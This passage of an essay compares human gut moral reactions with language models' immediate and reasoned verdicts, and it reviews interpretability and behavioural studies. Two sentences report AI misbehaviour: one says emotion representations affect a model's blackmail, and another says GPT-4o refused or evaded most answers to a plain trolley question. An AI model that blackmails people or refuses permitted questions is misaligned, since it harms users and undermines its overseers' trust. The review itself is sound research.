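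Careful thinking also needs a starting point. Someone reasoning about climate policy has to decide how much the interests of future people count, and whether countries that emitted more owe more. She can use reasoning to work out what follows from an answer and whether it conflicts with her other beliefs. But if she has to judge some basic claims by how they seem to her, she can't replace all her intuitions with reasoning.

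### Slow thinking and correct thinking

In *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, De Neys warns against concluding that utilitarian judgments are correct because they come from System 2, as Type 2 processing is often called. He rejects both premises that make this conclusion tempting. The first, drawn from research on logic and probability, is that System 2 is associated with correct answers. The second, from Greene's theory, is that utilitarian judgments come from System 2.

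A standard puzzle shows why people associate slow thinking with correct answers. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Bago and De Neys have found evidence that correct answers to this puzzle are often intuitive, as consequentialist answers to moral dilemmas often are, so people who get it right may not have corrected a quick mistake by thinking slowly.

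The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true. We can check slow thinking's answer to the ball puzzle by adding up the two amounts, but we have no comparable check on whether it is right to push the man. Slow thinking can also go wrong, as when someone spends a long time inventing reasons for a verdict she reached immediately.

### Street's argument against moral realism

Singer and Greene try to discredit some moral judgments and keep others. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution creates a problem for a whole theory, realism about value, which holds that some things are good or bad, or right or wrong, independently of anyone's attitudes. Evolution has strongly influenced what people value. For example, people who cared for their children left more descendants than people who didn't. Street asks realists how this influence relates to the independent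 truths about value.

If evolution shaped our values without any relation to independent moral truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to match them. A moral realist could instead say that evolution favoured ancestors who recognised those truths. Street thinks this is bad science, because caring for children would have helped our ancestors to reproduce whether or not it was independently good. We can therefore explain why it spread without supposing that anyone recognised a truth about it.

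On Berker's summary, Street argues that our value judgments would be unjustified *if* certain kinds of realism were true. Her argument therefore allows someone who gives up realism to be justified in believing that cruelty is wrong. Richard Joyce uses similar considerations to reach the more sceptical conclusion that all moral judgments are unjustified. Bedke adds that such arguments are not a special problem for intuitionists, because they also apply to other accounts of moral knowledge.

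Singer thinks that consequentialist intuitions escape selective debunking, because they do not seem to him to come from our evolutionary past. This is less plausible for the intuition that pain is bad, which evolution can easily explain, than for the intuition that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own child's. Evolution has more trouble explaining the second, since acting on it would have left our ancestors with fewer descendants. Perhaps people arrived at it by reasoning about their concern for those close to them. But it may then be a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, and Greene wrote in 2008 that inclinations which evolved as by-products are unlikely to match an independent moral truth. Berker observes that this is as much a problem for consequentialists as for deontologists.

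Greene can avoid Street's argument because he claims only that consequentialist principles are the best available standard for making public decisions, not that they are true. However, this weakens his complaint about deontological judgments. If there is no independent moral truth, consequentialist judgments fail to track it too. A deontologist could also recommend respect for rights as a standard for public decisions. Greene would have to show that his standard works better, and he can't do this by explaining where the two kinds of judgment came from.

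Greene is also unsure where debunking should stop. He asks, without answering, whether people should feel uneasy about loving their own children more if they do so only because those children share their genes. He remarks that someone who refused to act on any tendency with an amoral evolutionary cause would be refusing to be human.

### Internalists and reliabilists

Philosophers can agree about what caused a belief and still disagree about whether the person is justified in holding it. *Internalists* think justification depends on what is available from the person's own point of view, including how things seem to her. Huemer's phenomenal conservatism is an internalist principle. *Reliabilists* think justification depends on whether the process that produced the belief generally produces true beliefs, even if the person knows nothing about the process.

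Suppose Tomas and Greta both judge that it is wrong to push the man in Footbridge, and do so only because pushing him involves personal force. Suppose too that personal force is morally irrelevant, and that reactions to it are unreliable in cases like this. Greta has read the experiments and accepts them, but Tomas has never heard of them.

An internalist such as Huemer can say that Tomas is justified, because pushing seems wrong to him and he has no reason to doubt it, and that Greta has lost this justification, because what she has read is an undercutting defeater. A reliabilist would say that neither was ever justified and that Greta has found this out. For the internalist, a person's justification changes when she learns about the origin of her judgment, so a misleading experiment could undercut a reliable judgment. A reliabilist may accept this too, if she also requires that a person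 have no good reason to distrust the process that produced the judgment.

Reliabilists have to decide how broadly to describe the process that produces a judgment. A reaction against shoving people in front of vehicles gives the right verdict nearly every time in ordinary life. The process is probably reliable if we describe it as "reacting to violence", but it may not be if we describe it as "reacting to violence that would save more lives". Greene's principle about unfamiliar problems supports the narrower description, but someone still has to defend it. To measure the process's reliability under either description, we would also need to know which verdicts are correct.

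### What the source can and cannot settle

A belief's source matters most when nothing else supports the belief. Greene returns to Singer's comparison of the drowning child with distant children in need. He asks us to suppose that people judge the two cases differently only because distant children do not trigger their emotions, and that their emotions work this way only because our ancestors could not interact with people far away. He doubts that anyone who accepted this explanation could comfortably keep saying that ignoring the distant children is justified. His own view of charity became more demanding when he thought about it, although he admits he does not want to give up most of what he owns.

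Someone might instead believe that she had a stronger duty at the pond because nobody else was there to help. That reason does not depend on distance, so Greene would have to show that it was mistaken or that her belief did not rest on it. Greta could likewise ask whether it is wrong to use the man's death as a means, however he dies. If that still seemed wrong to her after she had set aside the thought of pushing him with her hands, the experiments on personal force would not have undercut her judgment.

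Berker imagines the neuroscientific result most favourable to a debunker. He supposes researchers find that a brain area active whenever people make a certain obvious error in logic is also active whenever they judge that killing infants is wrong. Nobody should start to approve of killing infants because of this finding. People might reasonably look for a similar error in their thinking about infanticide. If they found one, the error would be their reason to give up the judgment, and the scan would only have helped them find it.

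## Whether a model's immediate verdicts resemble gut reactions

A language model's immediate verdict resembles a gut reaction in that it comes before any stated reasoning. Gut reactions are also typically automatic, emotional and hard to explain, and they can depend on past approval and on wording. A model's verdict could have some of these features and lack others. Researchers with access to the model's weights can look for them by recording every number in its computation and changing any of them, whereas psychologists have to infer what produces a person's moral judgments from answers, hesitations and coarse brain scans.

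### How a model produces "wrong"

Suppose a model has to supply the next token after "Reading a friend's diary without permission is morally". The model represents each token as a list of numbers, which each layer updates in two steps. *Attention* carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so "friend" can affect the numbers for "diary". A *feed-forward network* then transforms each token's numbers separately. Both steps add their results to the existing list instead of replacing it, so the list for the last token, "morally", gradually accumulates information about the whole sentence.

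After the last layer, the model multiplies that list by a fixed matrix, which gives a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

> probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*)

If "wrong" scores 6, "acceptable" 4, "questionable" 3 and every other token far less, the three exponentials are about 403, 55 and 20. The probability of "wrong" is then about 84%. If software picks the token at random according to these probabilities, the model will complete the sentence with something other than "wrong" in about 16 runs out of 100.

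A model's verdict is immediate when the model writes no steps before giving it. This differs from haste in a person, who stops thinking sooner under a deadline than she otherwise would. A standard model runs through the same number of layers for each token, however hard the dilemma is, and asking it to hurry doesn't remove any of them. The verdict may still depend on unwritten steps, so it need not be immediate in Prichard's sense, in which a judgment rests on no premises.

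### Reasoning inside a forward pass

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such steps in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer affects the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later in the text, and averaged this effect over a thousand prompts. This gave them a direction in the activations for each word, so they can list the words whose directions are most active at any moment. The *J-space* is their name for the part of the activations that a few of these directions can account for. It contains at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

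When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it answered 49 without writing any working. In the layers before the answer, 21 ranked highest first, then 42, then 49. In another prompt, the researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, and when they replaced its direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swaps like this produced the answer matching the new intermediate step 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

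A single forward pass can therefore contain something like deliberation, in which a later step uses the result of an earlier one. But much of what the model does doesn't need such steps. In another experiment, the researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues suggest calling a task automatic for a model if the model can do it without the J-space, and note that this will not always match what is automatic for people.

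These experiments concerned languages, sums and facts, but the same definition could apply to moral verdicts. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), removing the J-space's most active contents left the model about as good as before at classifying the sentiment of a text and answering multiple-choice questions, but reduced its performance on multi-step reasoning almost to zero. A one-word verdict on reading a friend's diary seems more like classifying sentiment than like the sum, so it would probably survive the removal. A verdict on the minister whose brother won a contract might not, if the model first has to represent that the minister favoured him. Researchers could test this by replacing "favouritism" with "coincidence" partway through the pass. If the verdict changed, it would resemble Sidgwick's quick, half-conscious reasoning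 more than a gut reaction.

### Whether a model can report what produced its verdict

The Spanish experiment shows that a model, like a person explaining a gut reaction, can fail to identify what produced its behaviour. After the swap, the model named the wrong language but kept writing in the right one, so different representations controlled its report and its writing.

Missing information can also become available when someone asks for it. Gurnee and colleagues had the model continue passages with lines of roughly equal length. It broke its own lines in about the right place, though no numbers appeared in the J-space. When they asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared there and the model answered correctly. This suggests that a model has at least some access to what its automatic processing uses, but it doesn't show that the model can report how it chose where to break the line.

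If someone asks a model why it answered "wrong", it produces the explanation in further forward passes, which process text that now includes the word "wrong". Attention also gives these passes access to the earlier activations, so the explanation may be accurate, but it could equally be a plausible reason that people usually give for such a verdict. Similarly, participants who attributed their tolerance of electric shocks to their boyhood radios gave a plausible reason that may not have been the real one. With a model, a researcher can at least test the explanation directly by altering the model's representation of the stated reason and seeing whether the verdict changes.

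### Moral concepts and past approval

A model that had only learned to attach "wrong" to certain words would need little internal organisation. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for more organisation than that in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They used Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Haidt and others, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

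For each foundation, the researchers calculated a direction *v* from the activations at the last token of short scenarios, using the difference of averages common in steering. They then calculated *v·h*, where *h* is the model's activations, for Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. If *v* captures loyalty, posts labelled "loyalty" should score higher than others. The models separated the foundations in ways that matched the human labels, and adding the directions to the activations shifted the models' moral outputs predictably.

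Yu and colleagues take this as evidence against "moral mimicry", the superficial matching of phrases from the training text. It is evidence against very shallow mimicry, but a good mimic would also need to distinguish a betrayal from an unfair division of money. And a direction that identifies loyalty as the topic of a text does not show whether the model will condemn what the text describes.

The study included each model both before and after the later training in which developers reinforce preferred answers. The moral directions were already present before this training, which then changed some of them. So a model first acquires moral distinctions by predicting what people write, and approval only later affects how it uses them. In this way, a model is more like the respondent who repeats what a teacher told her and only afterwards finds out which answers please people than like Leo, who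 learned not to report people because his classmates shunned him.

The later training can also add reactions. In an example from Anthropic, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medicine without seeming to know it is dangerous. In the fully trained model, "dangerous" and "WARNING" appeared in the J-space while the model was still processing the message. Before the later training, they appeared only once it began its reply. The fully trained model's reaction looks like a quick evaluation that precedes any decision about what to say. But models still differ greatly from people, because a model's weights normally stay fixed after training, while a person's reactions keep changing as she gets older. A disapproving user can therefore affect the rest of a conversation without changing how the model responds in the next one.

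### Representations of emotion

If gut reactions are usually emotional, the comparison depends partly on whether anything in a model plays the role of emotion. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, in which a character felt that emotion. To get an "emotion vector" for each emotion, such as fear, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns that were also common in neutral text.

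These emotion vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one prompt, the user said they had just taken a dose of Tylenol for back pain. When the researchers changed only the number of milligrams, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, the vectors' activity changed too.

They also tested whether the vectors affect what the model chooses. They asked it which of two activities it would prefer, A or B, and compared the scores it gave those two tokens, so the choice was as immediate as a one-word verdict. They did this for every pair of 64 activities and used the results to give each activity an Elo rating, like those used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. When the researchers added the "blissful" vector to the tokens describing an activity, its rating rose by 212 points on average.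 Adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point rise would take an activity from winning half its comparisons with another to winning about 77% of them.

Sofroniew and colleagues call this a "functional emotion", meaning that the model behaves somewhat as a person with that emotion would, because of an internal representation of the emotion. They report that such representations also affect serious misbehaviour, including blackmail. They do not claim that the model feels anything, and they warn that the mechanism may be very different from emotion in the brain. They also found no emotional state that persists in the model's activity. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, which may be the user's or a story character's.

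The preference experiment is good evidence that these representations influence immediate choices, but the model was choosing between activities, not making moral judgments. Adding the "hostile" vector to the description of an activity might also make the model interpret the activity itself as hostile, in which case it would be responding to a different activity. A closer parallel to Wheatley and Haidt's hypnosis experiment would add the "disgusted" vector only at a neutral word such as "often", and then ask whether the man in the story acted wrongly. If the model condemned him more than it did without the vector, his actions could not explain the difference.

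### Emotion in the prompt

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) had a similar aim but gave the emotion to the narrator of the situation being judged. They took 4,678 contested situations from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and made two new versions of each with different emotions. In one pair, the narrator buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting one from a shelter, "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated each version from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

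Positive emotions mostly raised the ratings and negative ones mostly lowered them. Qwen-3-8B, a small model, showed the largest average changes, of 1.21 and 1.15 points. In a second set of situations, the researchers compared reasonable claims, such as expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary, with unreasonable ones, such as expecting him to pay because one has cheated on him. In up to 20% of groups, adding an emotion reversed which kind of claim got the higher average rating.

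| | Rating change, positive emotion | Rating change, negative emotion | Reversals (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Four human raters | +0.20 | +0.25 | not tested |

Larger models generally moved less, and the effect was small for GPT-5.1. Saim and Jiang conclude from the human ratings that people do not show the models' pattern. Four raters and 100 situations are weak evidence for a claim about people, especially since one rater did show the pattern and the average change for negative emotions ranged from −0.26 to +0.85.

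More importantly, the emotion in these prompts is the narrator's, and only an emotion in the judge would make a verdict resemble a gut reaction. The narrator's feelings can also be evidence about what he did and what sort of person he is. Remorse raised the ratings despite being unpleasant, and relief tended to lower them. A calm human judge might respond the same way, since remorse suggests that someone recognises a fault, and relief may suggest that he expected to be caught. Some of these shifts may therefore be reasonable responses to information. It is harder to defend ranking an unreasonable claim above a reasonable one because both narrators feel sad.

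### Context and wording

The best direct comparison between models' immediate verdicts and people's gut reactions comes from Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They tested 22 models with reasoning turned off and told 132 people to go with their "gut feeling". The scenarios set a moral rule against some benefit of breaking it. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers then altered a scenario by spelling out the good consequences of breaking the rule, describing the suffering vividly, or turning strangers into family.

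All three changes made both people and models more willing to break the rule. Most of the models' average shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points. Models typically shifted most when the consequences were explicit, while people shifted by 12.2 points when the case involved family, 10.5 when the suffering was vivid and 8.3 when the consequences were explicit. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that people respond less to consequences when they answer intuitively, because thinking about consequences is slow. Bago and De Neys's results make this doubtful. The three human figures also have margins of error wide enough that their order may be due to chance.

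A better question is whether the changes affect people's and models' verdicts in the same scenarios. The researchers calculated the correlation between the two effects across 20 scenarios, for each model and each type of change. With so few scenarios, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be clearly different from zero, and only 6 of the 66 did. Most were positive, so there may be some resemblance, but it is weak. For GPT-5.1, none was above 0.11. Models may therefore be about as sensitive to context as people who follow their gut feelings, without being sensitive to it in the same scenarios.

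These changes also differ from those in framing experiments because they are morally relevant, or at least many people think they are. Someone who would break the law for her child but not for a stranger isn't making the same mistake as someone who answers differently when "200 will be saved" becomes "400 will die". Sauter and Schirmer averaged their results over three forms of question and both orders of the options, because earlier studies had found that paraphrases and even formatting can change a model's verdict. Wording affects both models and people, but not always for the same reason. A person who has just condemned the push may judge Switch more harshly to be consistent, but a model that gets each case in a new conversation has no earlier verdict to match.

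The cause might instead be the words in the prompt. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, examined which units of one small model were most active on 54 moral prompts, using automatically generated descriptions of what each unit responds to. In trolley cases, the descriptions of some of the most active units concerned machinery, such as levers, rather than ethics. The researchers propose that incidental words may activate associated features, which then change the verdict. This is still a hypothesis because they did not alter any of the units, and they explicitly do not claim that the model's activity is structured like human moral thought.

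Models can also exaggerate human biases in moral decisions, according to 2025 work by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder that Sauter and Schirmer cite. One such bias is *omission bias*, the tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. This bias makes it harder to interpret another of Sauter and Schirmer's results, that 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule in the original scenarios. In the hostage case, following the rule also means doing nothing, so a model that favours inaction would appear to be following the rule. The CNI model's four versions of each dilemma could distinguish rule-following from a preference for inaction.

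### Verdicts as stored values

An immediate verdict may be more like a stored value than an emotional reaction. Developers reward some answers and not others, training records the result in the weights, and the model later produces "wrong" without reviewing what made the act bad. If so, the verdict could persist after the reasons for it no longer apply, as Leo's sense of disloyalty did.

That a verdict comes from stored weights is not enough to show that it resembles a gut reaction. A model's ability to add is also stored in its weights, yet Claude computed 21 and 42 on the way to 49. The verdicts' sensitivity to consequences is some evidence that they also involve computation, since a fixed value for "killing the leader" would not change when killing him prevented more deaths. But the added text also contained phrases like "to prevent greater loss of life", which people often use to justify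 actions. A model could have learned to approve of acts described with such phrases, in which case it would be using a stored value for the phrase.

The experiment with the rats that no longer wanted food suggests a better test. Researchers could take an act that a model almost always condemns and remove the harm without adding any words of justification. One prompt might describe an actor stabbing a colleague with a steel knife, and another the same scene with a knife whose blade slides into the handle. If the model still answered "wrong" to the second prompt, its verdict would be a stored value for stabbing. Stage knives are common enough in writing that the model might have a stored response to them too, so the researchers would also need stranger examples.

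They should also record the emotion vectors. Suppose a model answered "not wrong" while a vector such as "afraid" stayed as active as it had been for the steel knife. The model would then in one respect resemble the people whose blood vessels constricted during pretend violence, because a response to violence would have persisted in a case it did not classify as wrong.

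## How reasoning changes a model's moral verdicts

A model might immediately answer "wrong" when one actor stabs another with a stage knife, but answer differently if it first wrote a few lines about the knife. To learn how often reasoning changes a verdict, researchers need the same model's immediate and reasoned verdicts on the same case. Several studies have instead compared immediate verdicts from one model with reasoned verdicts from another, which makes the results hard to interpret.

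### Comparing different models

In *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2026) gave successive OpenAI models the Switch and Footbridge dilemmas. o1-mini, which writes a chain of thought before answering, accepted the sacrifice more often than GPT-4o, which does not. They concluded that ChatGPT gives "decisively more utilitarian" answers as its capacity grows. Greene's original theory would predict this if reasoning affected models the way he thought it affected people.

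But OpenAI also trained the two models differently, and training can change moral verdicts by itself. For *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. They scored each model on the dilemmas where the groups differed in size, from 0 (always spares the smaller group) to 1 (always spares the larger). A further round of training on preferred answers raised three models' scores by 0.06, 0.08 and 0.13.

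They also compared six reasoning models with their closest ordinary counterparts, and the reasoning models spared the larger group more often on average. Two of the pairs each compared a single Qwen 3 model with its thinking mode on and off, and the scores differed by only 0.02 and 0.05. In the other four pairs, which also differed in training, the gaps were 0.02, 0.16, 0.25 and 0.29. The Qwen 3 models already scored 0.92 and 0.95 with thinking mode off, which left little room to rise, so their small gaps don't establish that training explains most of the difference. The researchers had also told the ordinary models to reason step by step, so they were comparing two ways of reasoning rather than reasoning with no reasoning.

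To rule out differences in training, Samway and colleagues also tested the same models with two instructions, one to decide and then explain, and the other to reason and then decide. Reasoning first raised the average score from 0.64 to 0.79.

The models' reasoning before a decision contained a larger share of deontological rationales than their explanations afterward. This is less surprising given how the researchers classified the rationales. They counted "egalitarianism", the idea that all lives have equal value, as deontological, but models that appealed to it more often also tended to save the larger group more often. A consequentialist could give the same rationale, because counting lives assumes that each life counts equally.

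### One model with reasoning on and off

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, kept the prompt the same and switched reasoning on and off in five models. The 100 scenarios included trolley problems, taboo acts, current policy questions, pairs of paraphrases, and sets of three cases that differed in who was involved. Each model judged each scenario three times per mode, and Madur took the majority verdict for each mode. The models also chose the ethical framework behind each verdict from six options, such as "utilitarian" and "care ethics". The answer form put the verdict before the explanation, so with reasoning off the verdicts were immediate.

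| Model | Verdict changed | Named framework changed | Average reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Some of these changes are probably noise. The three samples disagreed on the verdict in 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. If a model is equally likely to give either verdict on a scenario, three samples will disagree 75% of the time, and two majority votes will differ 50% of the time. A model whose samples disagreed on 7 scenarios could therefore show four or five changed verdicts even if reasoning made no difference.

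One changed verdict out of 100 is therefore no evidence of an effect, and GPT-5.5's six changes may be partly due to chance. DeepSeek's eight and Qwen's nine are harder to attribute to chance, because Madur ran both models at a temperature of 0. At that setting the software always chooses the most probable token, which should leave little random variation.

The evidence that reasoning changes the framework is even weaker. Madur concludes that reasoning changes the framework label on a model's rationale more often than it changes the verdict. But the framework also varied between samples from the same mode in 4 to 22 scenarios, about as often as it changed between modes. A choice among six labels may be less stable than a choice between two verdicts.

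The amount of reasoning also varied widely. Claude averaged 33 tokens, roughly a sentence or two, so we can learn little from its stable verdicts about what long reflection would do. Gemini's lowest setting still allows a little reasoning, so its 1% comes from comparing very little reasoning with slightly more. Qwen wrote the most and changed the most verdicts, but GPT-5.5 changed nearly as many as DeepSeek with less than a tenth of the reasoning. Five models are too few to show whether longer reasoning changes more verdicts.

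The average effect of deliberation on people is also small, but it measures the net shift in one direction, while Madur counted changes in both directions.

### Agreement between models

Madur found that models agreed with each other about as much with reasoning on as with it off. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.78 with reasoning off and 0.79 with it on. We might expect reasoning to increase agreement if it led models towards better-supported verdicts.

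The high average partly reflects easy or famous cases. All five models accepted Switch in their immediate verdicts, and it almost certainly appeared many times in their training data. They disagreed on 21 scenarios, including Footbridge, where only Gemini accepted the push. On these 21, alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23 with reasoning, but the 95% interval for the difference (−0.05 to 0.36) includes zero. A separate test, which counted how many pairs of models agreed on each scenario, found a significant improvement (*p* = 0.026), but Madur notes that it would not remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons in the study.

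Madur selected the 21 scenarios because the immediate verdicts conflicted. Some of those conflicts were probably accidents of sampling, which tend to disappear in a second run whether or not the models reason. Agreement on the other 79 scenarios started at 100%, so it could only fall, and in four of them one model dissented after reasoning. A second run with reasoning off would show how much of each change is due to reasoning.

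The paraphrase results provide no evidence that reasoning makes a model less sensitive to irrelevant wording. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs, both with and without reasoning, and Claude and DeepSeek dropped from ten to nine when they reasoned.

Reasoning made verdicts more uniform across the sets of three cases. With reasoning off, DeepSeek's verdict varied within three of the ten sets, and GPT-5.5's and Qwen's each varied within two. With reasoning on, each model's verdict varied within only one. Madur recommends reasoning for uses where fairness matters, but uniform verdicts are not always fairer. In one set, DeepSeek without reasoning excused an unemployed parent who stole from a supermarket when their children had not eaten for two days, and a working-class parent who stole when their pay was late, but condemned a middle-class professional who simply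 didn't pay. Most people think need matters morally here, so a model that treated all three alike would be more consistent but probably worse.

### Whether reasoning makes models more utilitarian

In March 2026, Johannes Himmelreich repeated Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl's experiment and then varied its wording (*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*). Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had opened their prompt with "You know the Trolley Problem", without describing the dilemma, then asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no and the number of deaths. Himmelreich also tried describing the case in full and asking whether the act was "morally permissible", in separate prompts. He sent each version 100 times to two ordinary models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. The table gives the percentage of answers that accepted the sacrifice.

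| | Switch: original | Switch: described | Switch: "permissible" | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

On Switch, the reasoning models were more decisive and less affected by wording than GPT-4o, but not more utilitarian. GPT-4o accepted the sacrifice in only 14% of its answers to the original prompt because 69% of them were refusals or gave no clear answer. When the prompt described the case or asked what was permissible, it accepted the sacrifice almost every time. Himmelreich attributes the evasions to safety training that reacts to a user asking "Should I?", which is plausible given how completely they disappeared under the other wordings. GPT-4o-mini's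 perfect scores are less informative than they seem, because it also answered "yes" when a version of Switch reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

Footbridge gave a different result, which partly supports Pfeffer and colleagues. When the prompt described the case, o3-mini accepted the push in 71% of answers and o3 in 43%, while the ordinary models never did. But on the original prompt, o3-mini refused to answer 86% of the time and o3 55% of the time, and o3's acceptance fell from 43% to 9% when the question became whether pushing is permissible. The highest figure on Footbridge, 92%, came from a model that doesn't reason. The reasoning and ordinary models are also different models, as before, so even a stable gap between them could have come from their training.

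Himmelreich also found a problem that affects every study of this kind. GPT-4o accepted the sacrifice in Switch 30% of the time on 5 March and 14% of the time on 14 March, with the same prompt and model version. He suspects that OpenAI changed the software around the model. A researcher who tested one mode on the first date and another on the second could have mistaken this 16-point drop for an effect of reasoning.

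### Closeness to human judgments

*Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs*, a study presented at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reports that models without reasoning gave verdicts closer to human intuitions than reasoning models did. It covered taboo acts, trolley problems and conflicts between principles for AI systems. Reasoning models tended to favour consequentialist or rule-based choices, sometimes at the expense of autonomy and privacy. Greene contrasts consequentialist judgments with rule-based ones, so this is not a shift towards consequentialism in particular.

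Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, found the opposite. Models with extended reasoning responded to moral dilemmas more like people did, and this advantage was larger among small models. He tested 75 models and settings on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. For people and for each model, he calculated how much nine factors, such as the characters' ages and the number of lives at stake, changed the choice, then measured the distance between the two sets of nine numbers. Because his comparison includes separately trained reasoning models as well as models with reasoning switched on and off, the advantage may not come from reasoning alone.

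The two results need not conflict, because the studies used different dilemmas and different sets of human answers. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' verdicts with millions of human votes on 27 trolley cases, many of them absurd. It found that reasoning models were more decisive but not always closer to the human majority.

Distance from the majority is also a poor measure of moral error. In one case used by Ding and colleagues, pulling the lever saves five people but kills the person who pulls it. In the human vote, 38% chose to pull it. In the researchers' main comparison, every model did, with or without reasoning, perhaps because a model has no life to lose. Takemoto's measure includes social status among its nine factors. If voters favoured executives over homeless people, a model that ignored status would be further from the voters' preferences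 but arguably more just.

### Which considerations the prompt raises

In the experiment with the largest effects, reasoning shifted verdicts in different directions depending on what the prompt mentioned. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had models act as members of a community of five that lived by fishing and vote on a law that would permanently remove one member, sometimes the voter. Under the harshest conditions, each member needed 7 fish per round and the lake could supply only 28, enough for four people.

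Some prompts began with a note. One said that the removed member would not survive long. Another said that the community may remove a member only after a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which had occurred. Seven models voted ten times each with reasoning off and ten times with it on. These are the votes for removal under the harshest conditions:

| Note | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
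|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 70 | 53 of 70 | +27 points |
| Removed member will not survive long | 34 of 70 | 45 of 70 | +16 points |
| Due process required | 30 of 70 | 18 of 70 | −17 points |

The note about due process lowered support for the law only from 34 votes to 30 with reasoning off, but from 53 to 18 with reasoning on. The 17-point fall in the last row, from 30 votes to 18, is uncertain, with an interval from −46 to +11. Rehm's claim that the note changed the effect of reasoning is better supported, with a change of −44 points and an interval from −66 to −20.

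The effect of reasoning also depended on whether the lake had enough fish. In 1,800 matched pairs of votes from five models, reasoning raised support for the law by 14 points when the lake could not feed everyone, but lowered it by 2 points when fish were plentiful and removal would have saved nobody. When models switched to supporting the law, they reported an ethical concern both with and without reasoning in 94% of cases. They were also much more likely to switch to support when the law would remove the voter than when it would remove someone else.

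Reasoning seems to have led models to give more weight to whatever the prompt made relevant, which was survival numbers in one case and a procedural rule in another. These results don't fit a general shift towards either consequentialism or deontology. Ng, Luke and Gawronski found something similar in people, who became more responsive to moral norms when they thought about reasons. But Rehm used only one law, in a fictional game, and models may treat a rule stated at the start of a prompt as an instruction to follow rather than a moral consideration to weigh.

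Reasoning also gives a model more computation, and that alone might change its verdicts. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tests this on two small models that often acted against their own stated moral judgments. Before choosing an action, each model either reasoned about what was at stake or restated the situation in detail without evaluating it, in at most 512 tokens either way. Reasoning about the stakes moved the models' choices further towards their own judgments than restating the situation did, so the content of the reasoning mattered as well as its length.

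The evidence is better for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than for OLMo-3-Instruct. Llama finished its reasoning within the limit 90% of the time, while OLMo finished only 8% of the time, so OLMo's choices mostly followed unfinished reasoning. A limit of 64 tokens gave no clear result. Claude's reasoning in Madur's experiment averaged about half that length, and Claude changed one verdict in a hundred.

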